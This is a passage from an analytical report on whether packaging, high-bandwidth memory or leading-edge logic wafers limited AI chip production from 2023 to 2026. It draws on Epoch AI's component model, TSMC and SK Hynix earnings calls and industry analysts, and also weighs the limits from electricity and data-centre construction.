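| N5-class logic wafers | 2.4 million wafers | 1/15 of a wafer | 36 million | 36 million |
| CoWoS packaging | 640,000 wafers | 1/13 of a wafer | 8.2 million | 8.2 million |
| HBM | $35 billion | $3,600 | 9.7 million | 6.5 million |

Packaging runs out first for the B200 and memory for the B300, even though supply is the same in both columns. An analyst who knows only how many chips a company plans to make therefore can't tell which input will limit production.

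The table counts all N5-class wafers as available to AI, which makes logic look plentiful. If AI designers could get less than about 23% of those wafers, logic would limit B200 output before packaging did. The wide range in packaging yield doesn't affect which input runs out first. A failed package wastes all three inputs, so a better yield raises every row by the same proportion.

### Epoch AI's component model

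Real production includes many types of chip, and some chips sit in warehouses. Epoch AI's component model applies the same arithmetic to everything that Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon made in 2024 and 2025.

Epoch AI divides each company's revenue from AI chips by estimated prices to estimate how many chips it sold, then adds chips that used up inputs without producing revenue. For example, when the United States restricted exports of Nvidia's H20 in April 2025, Nvidia wrote off stock that Epoch estimates at 600,000–700,000 chips. Half-finished chips are harder to count. Nvidia held $21.4 billion of inventory in January 2026, and Epoch has to guess how much of it was AI chips and how close they were to being finished. Google and Amazon leave half-finished chips with their manufacturing partners, so for them Epoch extrapolates from earlier production.

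Next, the model converts chips into inputs:

logic wafers = chips ÷ (chips' worth of dies per wafer × die yield × packaging yield)

CoWoS wafers = chips ÷ (packages per wafer × packaging yield)

HBM in dollars = chips × GB per chip × price per GB ÷ packaging yield

A chip sold in March uses a logic wafer made the previous autumn, so chip sales have to be compared with earlier wafer supply. Epoch AI originally assumed that wafers were fabricated about 16 weeks before the chip shipped, and that it was packaged about 8 weeks before, with memory delivered by then. It therefore compared 2025's chips with wafers made from roughly September 2024 to August 2025. Because supply was growing quickly, assuming a longer lag reduced the supply figure and increased AI's share of it. In a later version, Epoch counts wafers when TSMC ships them, which shortens the logic lag to about 10 weeks.

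Supply also has to be estimated, since TSMC does not publish wafer counts. In the fourth quarter of 2025, TSMC earned $8.01 billion from 3-nanometre wafers. At $20,000 each, that is about 400,000 wafers, close to the 385,000 estimated by SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm. If TSMC makes 90% of the world's leading-edge wafers, the world total is about 445,000. For CoWoS, Epoch takes analysts' figures for monthly capacity at the end of each year and draws a straight line between them. For HBM, it uses Micron's estimate of the whole market, $35 billion in 2025.

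Many of these numbers are uncertain, so Epoch AI uses a Monte Carlo simulation. It sets the lowest, most likely and highest plausible values for each parameter, draws a random value from the triangular distribution they define, and calculates every share. It repeats the draw and calculation 10,000 times and reports the median with a 90% interval. In about 5% of the draws for 2025, the four companies use more HBM than the world produced. That is impossible, so it gives some idea of the model's error. For CoWoS, this almost never happens over the full year, but it does in a meaningful fraction of draws for the first quarter.

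The intervals may still be too narrow. Epoch draws each parameter independently, so errors tend to cancel out, but real errors can be correlated. If Epoch overestimates yields for one large die, it probably does so for others. It is somewhat reassuring that JP Morgan's estimate of Nvidia's CoWoS use in 2024, 192,000 wafers, is close to Epoch's 187,000. The gap is wider for Google's chips in 2025, which JP Morgan put at 96,000 wafers and Epoch at 81,000, though JP Morgan's figure covers all of Broadcom's AI customers.

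### From shares to headroom

Epoch found in its 2025 analysis that the four designers used over 90% of the world's CoWoS and HBM supply but only about 12% of its leading-edge logic wafers. The headroom for each input is one divided by the designers' share of its supply.

| Input | Share used in 2025 | Headroom | Share in the later version | Headroom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoWoS packaging | over 90% | about 1.1× | 87% | 1.15× |
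| HBM | over 90% | about 1.1× | 90% | 1.1× |
| Leading-edge logic wafers | about 12% | about 8× | 10% | 10× |

With 2025's factories, AI chip output could have grown by about 10% before packaging and memory ran out, but about eightfold before logic wafers did. This gap is so large that revisions of a few percentage points hardly matter.

The eightfold figure is a rather theoretical ceiling. Reaching it would have meant no new iPhones or laptop processors, since Apple alone probably bought more 3-nanometre wafers in 2025 than all four AI designers together. The figure also depends on which wafers the analyst counts. Epoch pools the N5 and N3 classes, but a design made for one cannot use the other. In the SemiAnalysis report *The Great AI Silicon Shortage*, Chiam, Xie and Wang (2026) count only N3 wafers and expect AI to take just under 60% of them in 2026 and 86% in 2027, a headroom of 1.7×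 and then 1.2×. Part of the difference is that they also count the ordinary processors and networking chips in AI servers towards AI's share. But most new AI chips are moving to N3, so the N3 pool is the relevant one for a 2027 projection.

Headroom also leaves out new capacity. To check a projection, an analyst has to compare the growth it requires with the growth in supply. Take the 2.5-fold growth in yearly compute additions used in the capex test, from 13 million H100e in 2025 to 33 million in 2026. If each unit of input delivers 1.35 times as much compute as the year before, which is Dean's rate for silicon area, the designers need 1.85 times as much of everything. On the later shares that comes to:

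- 1.6 times the world's entire 2025 supply of CoWoS
- 1.7 times its entire 2025 supply of HBM
- about a fifth of its 2025 supply of leading-edge logic wafers

Epoch's figures for monthly CoWoS capacity (about 70,000 wafers at the end of 2025 and 100,000 at the end of 2026) imply that supply grows about 1.6-fold from 2025 to 2026, and the projection just about fits within that. Memory supply would have to grow by two-thirds in one year. Even that assumes memory per unit of compute falls at the same rate as silicon area, which is doubtful because the newest chips carry so much more memory.

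Even when manufacturing limits the world's total AI compute, a leading AI company can grow its own compute faster than the total for a while by taking a larger share, as OpenAI and Anthropic have done. Partly for that reason, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) considers chip constraints significant but unlikely to stop the largest models from scaling at current rates before 2030, provided investment continues.

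### Scarcity, concentration and lead time

People call an input a "chokepoint" or "bottleneck" because it limits output now, because few companies make it, or because nobody can expand its supply quickly. Evidence for one of these properties is often poor evidence for another.

Economists measure concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI):

HHI = 10,000 × the sum of the squared market shares

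On the Herfindahl-Hirschman index of market concentration, a market with one supplier scores 10,000, and one with four equal suppliers scores 2,500. US competition agencies consider anything above 1,800 highly concentrated. *Artificial Intelligence: Supply-Chain Chokepoints and the Reach of Industrial Policy* (Akimitsu, 2026) calculates the index for each layer of the AI supply chain, using data up to July 2026. EUV lithography machines score about 10,000, CoWoS packaging 8,100 and HBM 4,174, compared with 1,410 for cloud computing.

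A high index in these layers does not show that they limit output, though Akimitsu argues that it "reflects a genuine bottleneck" because chip designers have few or no substitutes for them. TSMC has about 90% of both leading-edge logic and advanced packaging, so the two have nearly the same index, yet their headroom differed by a factor of seven in 2025. HBM has half the index of packaging but was tighter by the end of that year, when the four designers took 97% of HBM and 84% of CoWoS. The index for EUV machines stays at the maximum as long as ASML is the only maker, regardless of demand. Akimitsu's table also lists electricity as a constraint but gives it no index, because the problem there is a wait of about five years to connect a new generator to the grid.

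The index does measure how much depends on one supplier. Akimitsu's better argument is about what happens if that supply stops. When the price of an input rises by 1%, the cost of the product rises by 1% times the input's share of total cost. The logic dies in a B200 cost about $900 of the $6,400 total, so doubling their price would raise the cost of the chip by roughly 14%. Nvidia sells the chip for $30,000–40,000, so the increase would matter little to it, but losing the dies altogether would stop production. Concentration is therefore the right measure for questions about war, earthquakes or export bans, but a weak one for forecasting next year's output.

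Inputs also differ in how long it takes to add capacity. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that building a chip factory takes three to five years. Announced schedules can be shorter. In October 2026 TSMC announced an additional 3-nanometre factory in Tainan, with mass production planned for the first half of 2028, according to the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻's *台积电法说会* (2026). CoWoS packaging capacity nearly doubled during 2025. A severe packaging shortage can therefore matter little to a five-year forecast. Logic wafers can limit output in three years even if they are plentiful today, because AI can use up the spare capacity faster than TSMC can build more.

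### Does a high share prove a bottleneck?

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) points out that AI would account for a high share of CoWoS and HBM use even in a glut, because suppliers make both almost exclusively for AI. A high share therefore doesn't show that either input limits AI chip production, just as the fact that cars use nearly all of the world's windscreens doesn't show that windscreens limit car production.

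The problem is worse for memory because Epoch's HBM total counts what suppliers sold, which leaves out idle factory lines. A 97% share therefore shows who bought the memory, but not whether suppliers could have made more. The CoWoS total is an estimate of capacity, so a falling share can reveal slack. That share fell from 99% in the first quarter of 2025 to 83% in the second, but the remaining 17% could be idle lines, customers Epoch does not track, or error.

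A low share also proves little. TSMC's leading-edge lines were already heavily used in 2024 and 2025, mostly to make chips for phones and computers. Epoch calls logic a "softer constraint" in those years because AI designers could outbid other customers for wafers, whereas getting more packaging or memory mostly meant waiting for new capacity.

*Measured from the feed* (2026), a study of the environmental footprint of AI video, uses AI's share of each input to infer which will run out first. In its mass-adoption scenario, the volume of AI video grows 60-fold between 2026 and 2030, and the number of GPUs grows with it. Citing Epoch's share estimates of 90% and 12%, the study concludes that supply limits "would bite first" in packaging and memory. Part of this reasoning is sound, because if AI already uses nearly all of an input, it can grow only as fast as suppliers add capacity, whether or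 not the input is scarce today. The order in which inputs would run out is less certain, since packaging lines are quicker to add than wafer factories. The study also acknowledges that the move to 3-nanometre chips will raise AI's share of logic considerably.

The behavior of buyers and sellers is better evidence, and for HBM in 2026 it is strong. All three suppliers had effectively sold out, and large customers reportedly offered to pay for new production lines at SK Hynix, including the EUV machines. Customers rarely offer to fund a supplier's production lines if they can simply order more.

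Prices are an imperfect guide to which input is scarcest. Memory rose from 52% of the cost of AI chip components in early 2024 to 63% in late 2025, according to Epoch AI, but much of that rise is because newer chips contain more memory. The price per gigabyte for the same generation of memory would be a better measure. Wafer prices are even less informative. *Foundry 2.0* (Zeng, 2026) reports that TSMC raised them by more than 5% while its 3-nanometre lines were running full. Nvidia earns a gross margin of about 80% on a B200, so AI customers could surely have paid much more. TSMC evidently rations its wafers by choosing among customers, so wafer prices can rise only slightly even during a severe shortage.

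When an input runs short, forecasters need to watch how suppliers allocate it. TrendForce's *AI Competition Turns into a Supply Chain Arms Race* (2026) reports that Nvidia booked wafers, packaging and memory early, while Google and others secured critical components late and ran short. Google could certainly have paid for more, so its shortage is good evidence of a physical limit. Chen's *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight as AWS, MediaTek, TPU shift* (2026) reports that by September 2026 TSMC was giving more 3-nanometre capacity to Amazon's chip unit. Because the lines are full, a larger allocation for one customer has to come from another customer or from new capacity.

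Executives' statements deserve less weight. Stratechery's *TSMC Risk* quotes TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, relaying cloud companies' view that "silicon from TSMC is a bottleneck". They may well be right, but a buyer who wants more wafers has reason to tell its supplier this. Focus Taiwan's *TSMC raises 2026 sales growth forecast to 44%, leaves capex unchanged* (2026) reports that in October 2026 TSMC's finance chief said demand for CoWoS remained strong and the company would ensure sufficient capacity. A company could say this whether the market was short of supply or balanced.

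A production line can be full without being the chokepoint. Chiam and colleagues note that TSMC plans its CoWoS capacity around the N3 wafers it expects to have, since packaging lines without wafers would waste money. Packaging can then run close to its limit even when the wafer supply is what limits chip output. The useful test, from the minimum rule, is whether more of an input, and nothing else, would lead to more chips.

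Export licensing decisions can depend on which input runs out first. US rules for licensing exports of Nvidia's H200 require evidence that sales to China will not reduce the capacity available to American customers, and Epoch AI lists assessing this among the uses of its model. An H200 has 141 GB of memory, so four H200s use about as much as three B200s. If memory is the bottleneck, every four H200s made for China displace about three B200s, but if memory, packaging and wafers all have slack, they displace none.

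### Substitution

The minimum rule is strict for a single design, but designers and suppliers have some ways around a shortage. Given time, designers can change the proportions, for example by putting less memory on a chip. They can also keep selling an older chip that uses N5 wafers when N3 is full. Chiam and colleagues expected Nvidia to ship more of its N5-class Blackwell chips than its N3-class Rubin chips in 2026, mainly because Blackwell production was more mature. According to TrendForce, most designs become final one to three years before production, so when a shortage appears, the designs of the chips it affects are usually already fixed.

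Capacity can also move from other products. Chiam and colleagues estimate that a quarter of the N3 wafers meant for smartphones in 2026, about 109,000 wafers, could make 0.7 million more Rubin chips or 1.5 million more of Google's TPUv7. The Rubins would provide more compute, about 4.2 million H100e compared with 3.5 million for the TPUs, assuming six H100e per Rubin (Dean's expectation) and 2.3 per TPUv7. Either option would also need additional packaging and memory.

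Memory makers can convert lines for ordinary memory (DRAM) to HBM, but each bit of HBM takes about three times as much wafer capacity. If shipments of phones, PCs and other consumer devices fell by 25%, the memory saved would equal nearly 80% of a year's HBM demand in bits, but the freed lines could make only enough HBM to meet about a quarter of that demand. Chiam and colleagues expect a smaller fall of 10–15%. They add that ordinary memory had become at least about as profitable as HBM, which leaves suppliers little reason to switch unless AI customers pay more. Still, the 1.1× headroom for HBM is somewhat too pessimistic, because total memory manufacturing capacity is much larger than the HBM market.

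Switching suppliers is easiest in packaging. Nvidia used Amkor, an outside packaging company, for H200s bound for China, and Google and Amazon are adopting EMIB, Intel's rival to CoWoS, to different degrees. Customers can also switch from Intel to TSMC. Asianet Newsable's *TSMC CEO Hints Company Could Back Up Customers* reports that when an analyst asked in October 2026 whether TSMC would help customers who had chosen Intel's process and then could not get enough of it, Wei indicated that it would. TSMC's 90% share of packaging therefore overstates how dependent AI chips are on it.

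HBM has three suppliers, but they are not interchangeable for every chip. For its newest designs, Nvidia wants memory that runs at about 11 gigabits per second per pin, and as of March 2026 Micron was behind SK Hynix and Samsung in reaching that speed. Buyers have the least choice in logic. Samsung and Intel trail TSMC at 3 nanometres, and because designers tailor a chip to one manufacturer's process, moving it means redoing much of the design. Tesla is having some of its chips developed for both Samsung and TSMC, which gives it a second source but requires doing part of the work twice.

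## Packaging, memory and logic wafers: the bottlenecks from 2023 to 2026

By mid-2023 Nvidia had sold every H100 it could make until early 2024, but it had enough of the processors that go into them. TSMC's N5 lines, which made these processors, were running below 70% of capacity because demand for phones, PCs and ordinary servers was weak. Nvidia ordered wafers well before it needed them, and TSMC stored them almost finished until the packaging lines had room. Patel, Xie and Wong (2023) reported this in *AI Capacity Constraints*, published by SemiAnalysis, the commercial research firm that later published Chiam and colleagues' work. The stockpile of unpackaged processors is strong evidence that packaging was the bottleneck. By 2026 the worst shortages were in memory and N3 wafers.

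### CoWoS packaging

AI chips need advanced packaging mainly because of their memory. Each HBM stack of that generation exchanges data with the processor over a connection 1,024 bits wide, sixteen times as wide as an ordinary memory module's. A circuit board can't hold that many wires that close together, so the processor and its memory stacks sit on an interposer.

The interposer is hard to make because it is large. The machines that print chip patterns can expose at most 26 by 33 mm at a time, an area known as the reticle limit, and the H100's processor die nearly fills it. An interposer has to hold the memory as well, so TSMC prints several of these areas side by side and joins them. The original silicon interposers are only about a tenth of a millimetre thick, and larger ones risk cracking. TSMC therefore developed CoWoS-L for its biggest packages. This version, used in the B200, has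 silicon only in the bridges between dies.

AI chips were already the main use of CoWoS when demand jumped in 2023, so AI companies had few other customers to outbid. According to Patel and colleagues, they had used up all the spare capacity by the end of the first quarter. TSMC then expanded quickly:

| End of year | CoWoS capacity (wafers a month) | Growth over the year |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 13,000–16,000 | |
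| 2024 | 35,000–40,000 | about 2.6-fold |
| 2025 | 65,000–75,000 | about 1.9-fold |
| 2026 | about 100,000 | about 1.4-fold |

Epoch AI takes the figures up to 2025 from TrendForce and the industry website SemiWiki. The last row is an Epoch estimate for a future date.

TSMC could expand this fast partly because it already had the floor space. In June 2023 it opened a packaging plant in Zhunan, Taiwan, with room for perhaps a million wafers a year, or about 83,000 a month. That figure covers several kinds of packaging, but it is more than five times TSMC's total CoWoS capacity at the end of 2023. TSMC mostly had to fill the building with equipment. It could also move some CoWoS steps to phone-chip packaging lines with spare capacity.

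Growth in packaging wafers overstates growth in chips because packages are getting larger. In 2023 the largest interposers were about 3.5 times the reticle limit. TSMC now mass-produces packages 5.5 times the limit with a yield above 98%, according to 聯合新聞網. It plans one 14 times the limit for 2028, with up to 20 HBM stacks. By area alone, a 300 mm wafer fits about 15 interposers of the current size but fewer than six of the planned size. The larger package also holds more processors, so computing power per packaging wafer need not fall. If the 98% yield applied to the B200, a packaging wafer would give nearly 16 working chips instead of the 13 calculated earlier, though that calculation may include failures that TSMC's figure excludes.

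Packaging still held back at least one company in 2026. Analysts reportedly cut their forecast of Google's AI chip output for the year from four million to three million because of limited CoWoS capacity, according to *American AI Companies Can’t Get Enough Chips* (2026) by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. In March 2026, Chiam and colleagues described industry-wide CoWoS capacity as "tight but easing".

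Customers also have more alternatives to TSMC's packaging than they had in 2023, when TSMC made and packaged even the AI accelerators of Intel's Habana division. Intel's EMIB, which Google and Amazon are adopting, places small silicon bridges directly in the package's base, so it needs no large interposer. The packaging specialists ASE and its subsidiary SPIL can take on CoWoS work, as Amkor has done for Nvidia. 聯合新聞網 reports that TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, acknowledged in October 2026 that rivals were competitive on cost in some cases, but said CoWoS remained customers' first choice. These alternatives can relieve a shortage of packaging but not of memory or logic wafers, because a chip that Intel packages still needs HBM and usually a TSMC wafer.

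### High-bandwidth memory

An HBM stack is a set of memory dies stacked on a base die that controls them. Its advantage is its wide, short connection to the processor. The wires are millimetres long instead of centimetres, so moving each bit takes much less energy. Without this connection, a fast processor would spend much of its time waiting for data.

HBM takes about three times as much wafer area per bit as ordinary memory (DRAM), for two reasons. The vertical wires and wide interface take up space on each die that could otherwise hold memory cells, and one bad layer can ruin a whole stack. If each layer had a 99% chance of working after assembly, 92% of eight-layer stacks would work, but only 89% of twelve-layer stacks. Chiam and colleagues expect the wafer-area ratio to approach four with HBM4, the generation that entered production in 2026, and to rise further with its successor, HBM4E.

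Their figures also give a rough idea of HBM's share of the memory industry. They put the memory freed by a 25% fall in consumer device shipments at almost 80% of HBM demand, but that is only 7% of total DRAM demand in 2026. HBM is therefore about 9% of all DRAM in bits. Because it needs three to four times as much wafer area per bit as ordinary DRAM, it uses 22–28% of the wafers. Doubling HBM output without new factories would cut the supply of ordinary memory by almost 30%, even if HBM needs only three times the area.

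AI companies have reason to resist that trade because their servers need a lot of ordinary memory too. Nvidia's Vera, the general-purpose processor that accompanies its Rubin chips, has 1,536 GB of it, three times as much as the previous model. HBM per AI chip also increased by 50% from Blackwell to Rubin, and Chiam and colleagues expect it to roughly quadruple with Rubin Ultra. Memory demand can therefore grow much faster than the number of chips.

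#### Suppliers and prices

In 2023 SK Hynix was the only company shipping large volumes of HBM3, the type of memory in most H100s, and it had over 95% of the HBM3 market. Samsung was preparing to follow. Micron had backed a competing design until 2018 and was still struggling to make the best version of an older generation. SK Hynix's share has since fallen to almost half of the HBM market, according to the bank Nomura, cited in Mediafax's *Cererea pentru cipurile AI este de două ori mai mare decât oferta* (2026). Micron estimates that the whole HBM market grew from $18 billion in 2024 to $35 billion in 2025.

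The best price evidence comes from ordinary memory, which competes with HBM for the same wafers. HBM's own price adjusts slowly because suppliers sell it under negotiated contracts. CNAS reports that some DRAM prices rose by more than 600% in 2025. In the third quarter of 2026, SK Hynix's average DRAM price rose by nearly 30%, according to Hardwareluxx's *SK hynix weiter mit historischen Umsatz- und Gewinnrekorden* (2026). The company made an operating profit that quarter of 83.3 trillion won (about $62 billion) on revenue of 104.6 trillion won, a margin of 80%.

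High prices for ordinary memory also weaken the incentive to convert production lines to HBM. Chiam and colleagues expected that the pressure on AI customers to offer more would become clearer in 2027, when buyers and suppliers settle the next round of HBM prices.

#### How long the shortage could last

SK hynix (2026) expects demand for memory to exceed supply through 2030, because the newest processes are difficult and new factories take a long time to build. According to 董's (2026) report on the company's October earnings call, *需求是供应的两倍！SK海力士电话会*, customers want more than twice what it can supply. The company also described its DRAM and HBM as "effectively sold out" through 2029.

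That last claim is weaker than it looks because it counts demand that SK Hynix is still discussing with customers. Signed long-term agreements cover a little over half of its capacity for 2027 and 2028. SK Hynix also benefits from the impression of a long shortage, and its shares rose almost 11% on the day of the call. The company expects cloud companies' capex to grow more than 60% in 2027, while Wall Street's consensus implies roughly 40%.

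Such demand has disappeared before. After the COVID-19 shortages, chip buyers placed the same order with several suppliers to make sure they got enough. Manufacturers expanded to meet the apparent demand and were left with idle factories and heavy losses. Earlier cycles like this had already helped reduce the number of major memory makers from more than 20 in the 1990s to three, and CNAS thinks this history makes the survivors reluctant to expand.

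The new agreements offer some protection. They usually run for five years and include deposits and an agreed price range, so cancelling one costs the buyer money. SK Hynix had signed them with 14 large customers by October 2026, up from ten a quarter earlier, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *SK hynix says DRAM, HBM booked through 2029* (2026). A shortage through 2027 therefore seems likely. The claim about 2030 is a forecast by an interested party, and it depends on AI spending continuing to rise.

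New supply will help only gradually. SK Hynix planned to have its M15X factory in full production by the end of 2026, with its first Yongin factory to follow. It expects the overall DRAM market to grow by about 25% in bits in 2027. For HBM to grow much faster than that, manufacturers will have to shift more wafers to it from ordinary memory.

Chip designers can partly work around the shortage with shorter memory stacks. Some customers plan to switch from twelve layers to eight, which yields 50% more stacks from the same number of memory dies. According to press reports, Nvidia is one of these customers and has also lowered its bandwidth requirement for HBM4. SK Hynix explained that customers want to build more accelerators from a limited supply of memory. Each accelerator then has less memory than planned, although denser dies in HBM4E make up much of the difference.

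### Logic wafers: from surplus to shortage

TSMC's 3-nanometre lines were running at about 70% of capacity at the start of 2025, according to CNAS, and at or above 100% by the end of the year. Utilisation can exceed 100% because TSMC runs machines beyond their planned output and postpones maintenance. The four large AI chip designers took only about a tenth of the world's leading-edge wafers in 2025, so the speed of this rise needs explaining.

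Most of it comes from several chip families moving to the same process within about a year. Phones and PCs had been the main users of N3 since TSMC began selling it in 2023, while most AI chips used the N5 class.

| Designer | Earlier generation | Next generation |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | Blackwell (N5 class) | Rubin (N3) |
| Google | TPUv6 (N5 class) | TPUv7 and TPUv8 (N3) |
| Amazon | Trainium2 (N5 class) | Trainium3 (N3) |
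| AMD | MI350 (N3) | MI400 (N3 and 2-nanometre) |

Nvidia's Vera processor, the switches that connect Rubin chips to each other, and newer networking chips from other companies also use N3, adding to the new demand from AI chips. A forecast based only on accelerators would omit these wafers.

Phone makers also still wanted N3 wafers. Chiam and colleagues estimate that phone makers planned to use 437,000 in 2026, and that all non-AI uses together would take just over 40% of output. That implies total N3 output of at least a million wafers, with roughly 600,000 or more going to AI. These numbers come from SemiAnalysis's own models, which it sells to clients and which outsiders can't easily check. CNAS reaches similar conclusions, but it takes several of its charts and judgements from SemiAnalysis, so their agreement is weaker confirmation than it appears.

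TSMC's accounts are better evidence, though they give revenue instead of wafers:

| Quarter | TSMC revenue | 3 nm share of wafer revenue | 5 nm share | High-performance computing | Smartphones |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q4 2025 | $33.7bn | 28% | 35% | 55% | 32% |
| Q2 2026 | $40.2bn | 30% | 33% | 66% | 22% |
| Q3 2026 | $46.7bn | 33% | 28% | 68% | 21% |

The first two rows come from TSMC's *Q4 2025 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026) and *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), and the third from 华尔街见闻's transcript of the October call. The last two columns are shares of total revenue. If wafers stayed a constant fraction of TSMC's revenue, sales of 3-nanometre wafers grew by about 60% in three quarters. Higher prices account for a small part of this growth. Over the same period, smartphone revenue fell by about 9%, while revenue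 from high-performance computing, which includes AI chips, server processors and PC chips, rose by about 70%. AI customers were evidently getting wafers that phone makers would otherwise have bought, although the figures start with a fourth quarter, when phone sales tend to be strong.

#### TSMC's account of the shortage

TSMC has said consistently for about a year that demand exceeds supply. Wei said in November 2025 that demand for advanced wafers was about three times what TSMC could make. In April 2026 he did not expect supply to meet demand before 2027, according to CNAS. *TSMC says AI demand affecting supply* (Wang, 2026) quotes him as saying in June, "We are trying not to become the bottleneck." In July he said the gap was far larger than outsiders imagined, according to TechNews' *魏哲家解析 AI 市況，先進製程產能缺口龐大，未來數年迎接極佳營運前景* (2026). In October TSMC still expected demand to exceed supply but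 avoided saying whether the shortage would worsen in 2027, according to ServerNews' *TSMC направляет «разведчиков» в США* (2026).

The threefold figure may be inflated, like SK Hynix's claim of double demand, because customers who expect rationing tend to ask for more than they need. TSMC's decisions are stronger evidence of demand. It normally stops adding capacity to a process once that process has reached its planned size, but it made an exception for N3, with plans for three new factories in July 2026 and another in October. TSMC would be unlikely to commit to factories that start production two years later if it doubted the demand. It also reportedly turned down requests from Nvidia and Broadcom for more capacity.

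TSMC has been slower than the memory makers to profit from scarcity. In January it described its pricing as "strategic, not opportunistic". Its operating margin in the third quarter of 2026 was 59%, compared with 80% at SK Hynix.

#### Why relief takes until 2027 or later

TSMC had too little factory space when the shortage began. It had cut its investment in 2023 and 2024, when its leading-edge lines had spare capacity, and it cannot increase N3 output much until it builds new clean rooms for more machines. Chiam and colleagues expected TSMC to fall short of demand for two years.

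None of the new N3 factories will be in production during 2026:

| Site | Planned start of volume production |
|---|---|
| Tainan, Taiwan | first half of 2027 |
| Arizona, second factory | third quarter of 2027 |
| Tainan, additional factory | first half of 2028 |
| Kumamoto, Japan, second factory | 2028 |

The Arizona date is a little earlier than TSMC had planned. Observer's *Chipmaking Titan C.C. Wei Eyes Texas as TSMC’s A.I. Demand Surges* (2026) reports that the company has also sent teams to look at sites in Texas, but any factory there would open too late to ease this shortage.

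Until then TSMC has to get more N3 wafers from its existing buildings. It is converting N5 equipment to N3 and moving some production steps to other factories. But Blackwell and older Nvidia chips use N5-class wafers, and Nvidia was expected to ship more Blackwells than Rubins in 2026. Switching an N5 line to N3 adds to the supply of Rubins and TPUs but may reduce the supply of Blackwells, so the gain in total AI compute is smaller than the gain in N3 wafers.

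Phone makers can free some N3 capacity by moving to the 2-nanometre process (N2). TSMC began mass production of N2 in late 2025 and expects the annual capacity of the N2 family to more than double in 2027. The move to N2 is one reason Chiam and colleagues expect AI to take 86% of N3 output that year. But CNAS reports that customers have already booked N2 capacity through 2028, and AI chip designers will want it too, starting with AMD for its MI400.

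### Which shortage was worse in late 2026

Chiam and colleagues wrote in March 2026 that "front-end capacity", meaning the factories that make logic and memory wafers, had replaced packaging as the main bottleneck. They called N3 one of the biggest constraints, if not the biggest. Memory was the next constraint, which they said customers would run into as soon as they had more logic wafers.

The switch to shorter HBM stacks suggests that some customers had reached that point by October. If N3 wafers alone had limited Rubin production, Nvidia could not have made more chips by putting less memory on each one. The evidence is limited because it comes from press reports and a memory supplier, and because the switch partly concerns chips that will ship later. Even so, it makes it hard to call logic the only bottleneck of late 2026.

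The bottleneck also differs by chip. Google's TPUv7 delivers less compute per N3 wafer than Nvidia's Rubin on the figures used earlier, so a wafer shortage affects it more. Nvidia's largest designs need the most memory per chip and the fastest kind, which makes Nvidia more vulnerable to an HBM shortage. A projection for 2027 should therefore estimate output under both the wafer and HBM limits and use the lower figure for each chip family.

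In March 2026, when sales of the H200 to China stalled, Nvidia moved its TSMC capacity from that chip to Rubin. CNAS cites this to show that older chips for China use up capacity that American companies need. The two chips do compete, but less immediately for wafers than CNAS implies, so the episode isn't clear evidence of a wafer shortage. The H200 uses an N5-class wafer and Rubin needs N3, so TSMC would have to convert equipment to switch wafer production from one to the other. Packaging capacity could move more directly, and so could HBM capacity with a change of generation.

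### Chips or electricity

Finished chips can only be used in a data centre with enough power to run them. According to CNAS, electricity for data centres was the most common limit on the buildout in 2024 and 2025. CNAS argues that chips became the tighter limit in 2026 and would remain so for at least another year.

Several executives agree that chips are the bottleneck. Sam Altman of OpenAI said that the bottleneck moves back and forth but that "right now, again, it's chips". An executive at Broadcom said that TSMC had reached its production limits, and Wei of TSMC has said that wafers, not electricity, are the bottleneck. Broadcom and TSMC sell chips, so their customers' views carry more weight. Those customers were divided, and Microsoft still named energy as its main concern in late 2025. But Microsoft had its own contracts and sites, and a company that has secured plenty of chips will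 notice a lack of power first.

TSMC sent teams to inspect the progress of American data centres and their power supply, because it would be left with idle factories if its customers couldn't use their chips. Wei said in October 2026 that the results were good and the cloud companies were well prepared. This is more useful evidence than a general expression of confidence, although TSMC published no figures and was speaking to investors.

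SK Hynix said on its October call that the power capacity secured by cloud companies had grown by more than 100% in a year. OpenAI's compute per gigawatt rose about 1.3-fold in 2024 and 1.4-fold in 2025. If the industry matched that, doubling the power would support roughly 2.6 to 2.8 times the compute. That would be enough for the 2.5-fold yearly growth used in the earlier checks, while a 25% increase in total memory output clearly would not be without a large shift towards HBM. But "secured" power may include contracts for sites that won't open for years, so the comparison probably makes electricity look like less of a constraint than it is.

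The evidence on construction is less encouraging. ServerNews reports that only half of the US data centres due to open in 2026 had begun construction by June, and that a large Oracle site in Wisconsin was having trouble getting a grid connection. A large data centre that hasn't started construction by June is unlikely to be running by December. Microsoft's capex for the third quarter also fell short of plan because outside suppliers delivered computing capacity late, though late chips could have caused the delay as easily as late buildings.

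Rental prices can't settle the dispute, although CNAS uses them as evidence of scarcity. An H100 cost more to rent in spring 2026 than it had several years earlier, which is remarkable for an old chip. But a renter pays for a chip that is already installed and has power, so the price would rise whether the shortage was of new chips or of powered sites to install them in.

Unused chips would be a better indicator. If electricity were the main limit, chips would pile up in warehouses and buyers would postpone their orders. Instead, up to October 2026, buyers were paying deposits on memory for years ahead and asking TSMC for more wafers than it could supply. Chip supply probably limited the world's total AI compute in 2026, while power and construction determined which companies could use the chips and when. Orders are an imperfect guide, though, because companies place them long before they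 know whether a site will open on time.

The two limits also affect each other. A company that expects to run short of power orders fewer chips, and TSMC and the memory makers then see less reason to build factories. CNAS points to this effect, which could explain part of the current chip shortage, since AI companies were complaining mainly about electricity in 2024 and 2025, when chipmakers were deciding how much to invest. Electricity could become the main limit again in 2027 and 2028 if the new N3 factories open on schedule and the delayed data centres do not.

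## How fast capacity can grow: supplier investment, lithography machines, clean rooms and staff

Most of the chips sold in 2028 will come from factories that chipmakers are paying for now, so the capex test applies to suppliers as well as buyers. In January 2026 TSMC planned to invest $52–56 billion that year, and in July it raised the plan to $60–64 billion. In October it kept this budget but raised its forecast of the year's sales growth to 44%, Focus Taiwan reports. TSMC had spent $40.6 billion by the end of September, including $13.8 billion in the third quarter, according to Market Business News' *TSMC forecasts another sales jump after profit rises 68.7%*. To meet its plan, it would have to spend $19–23 billion in the fourth quarter, at least 40% more than in the third.

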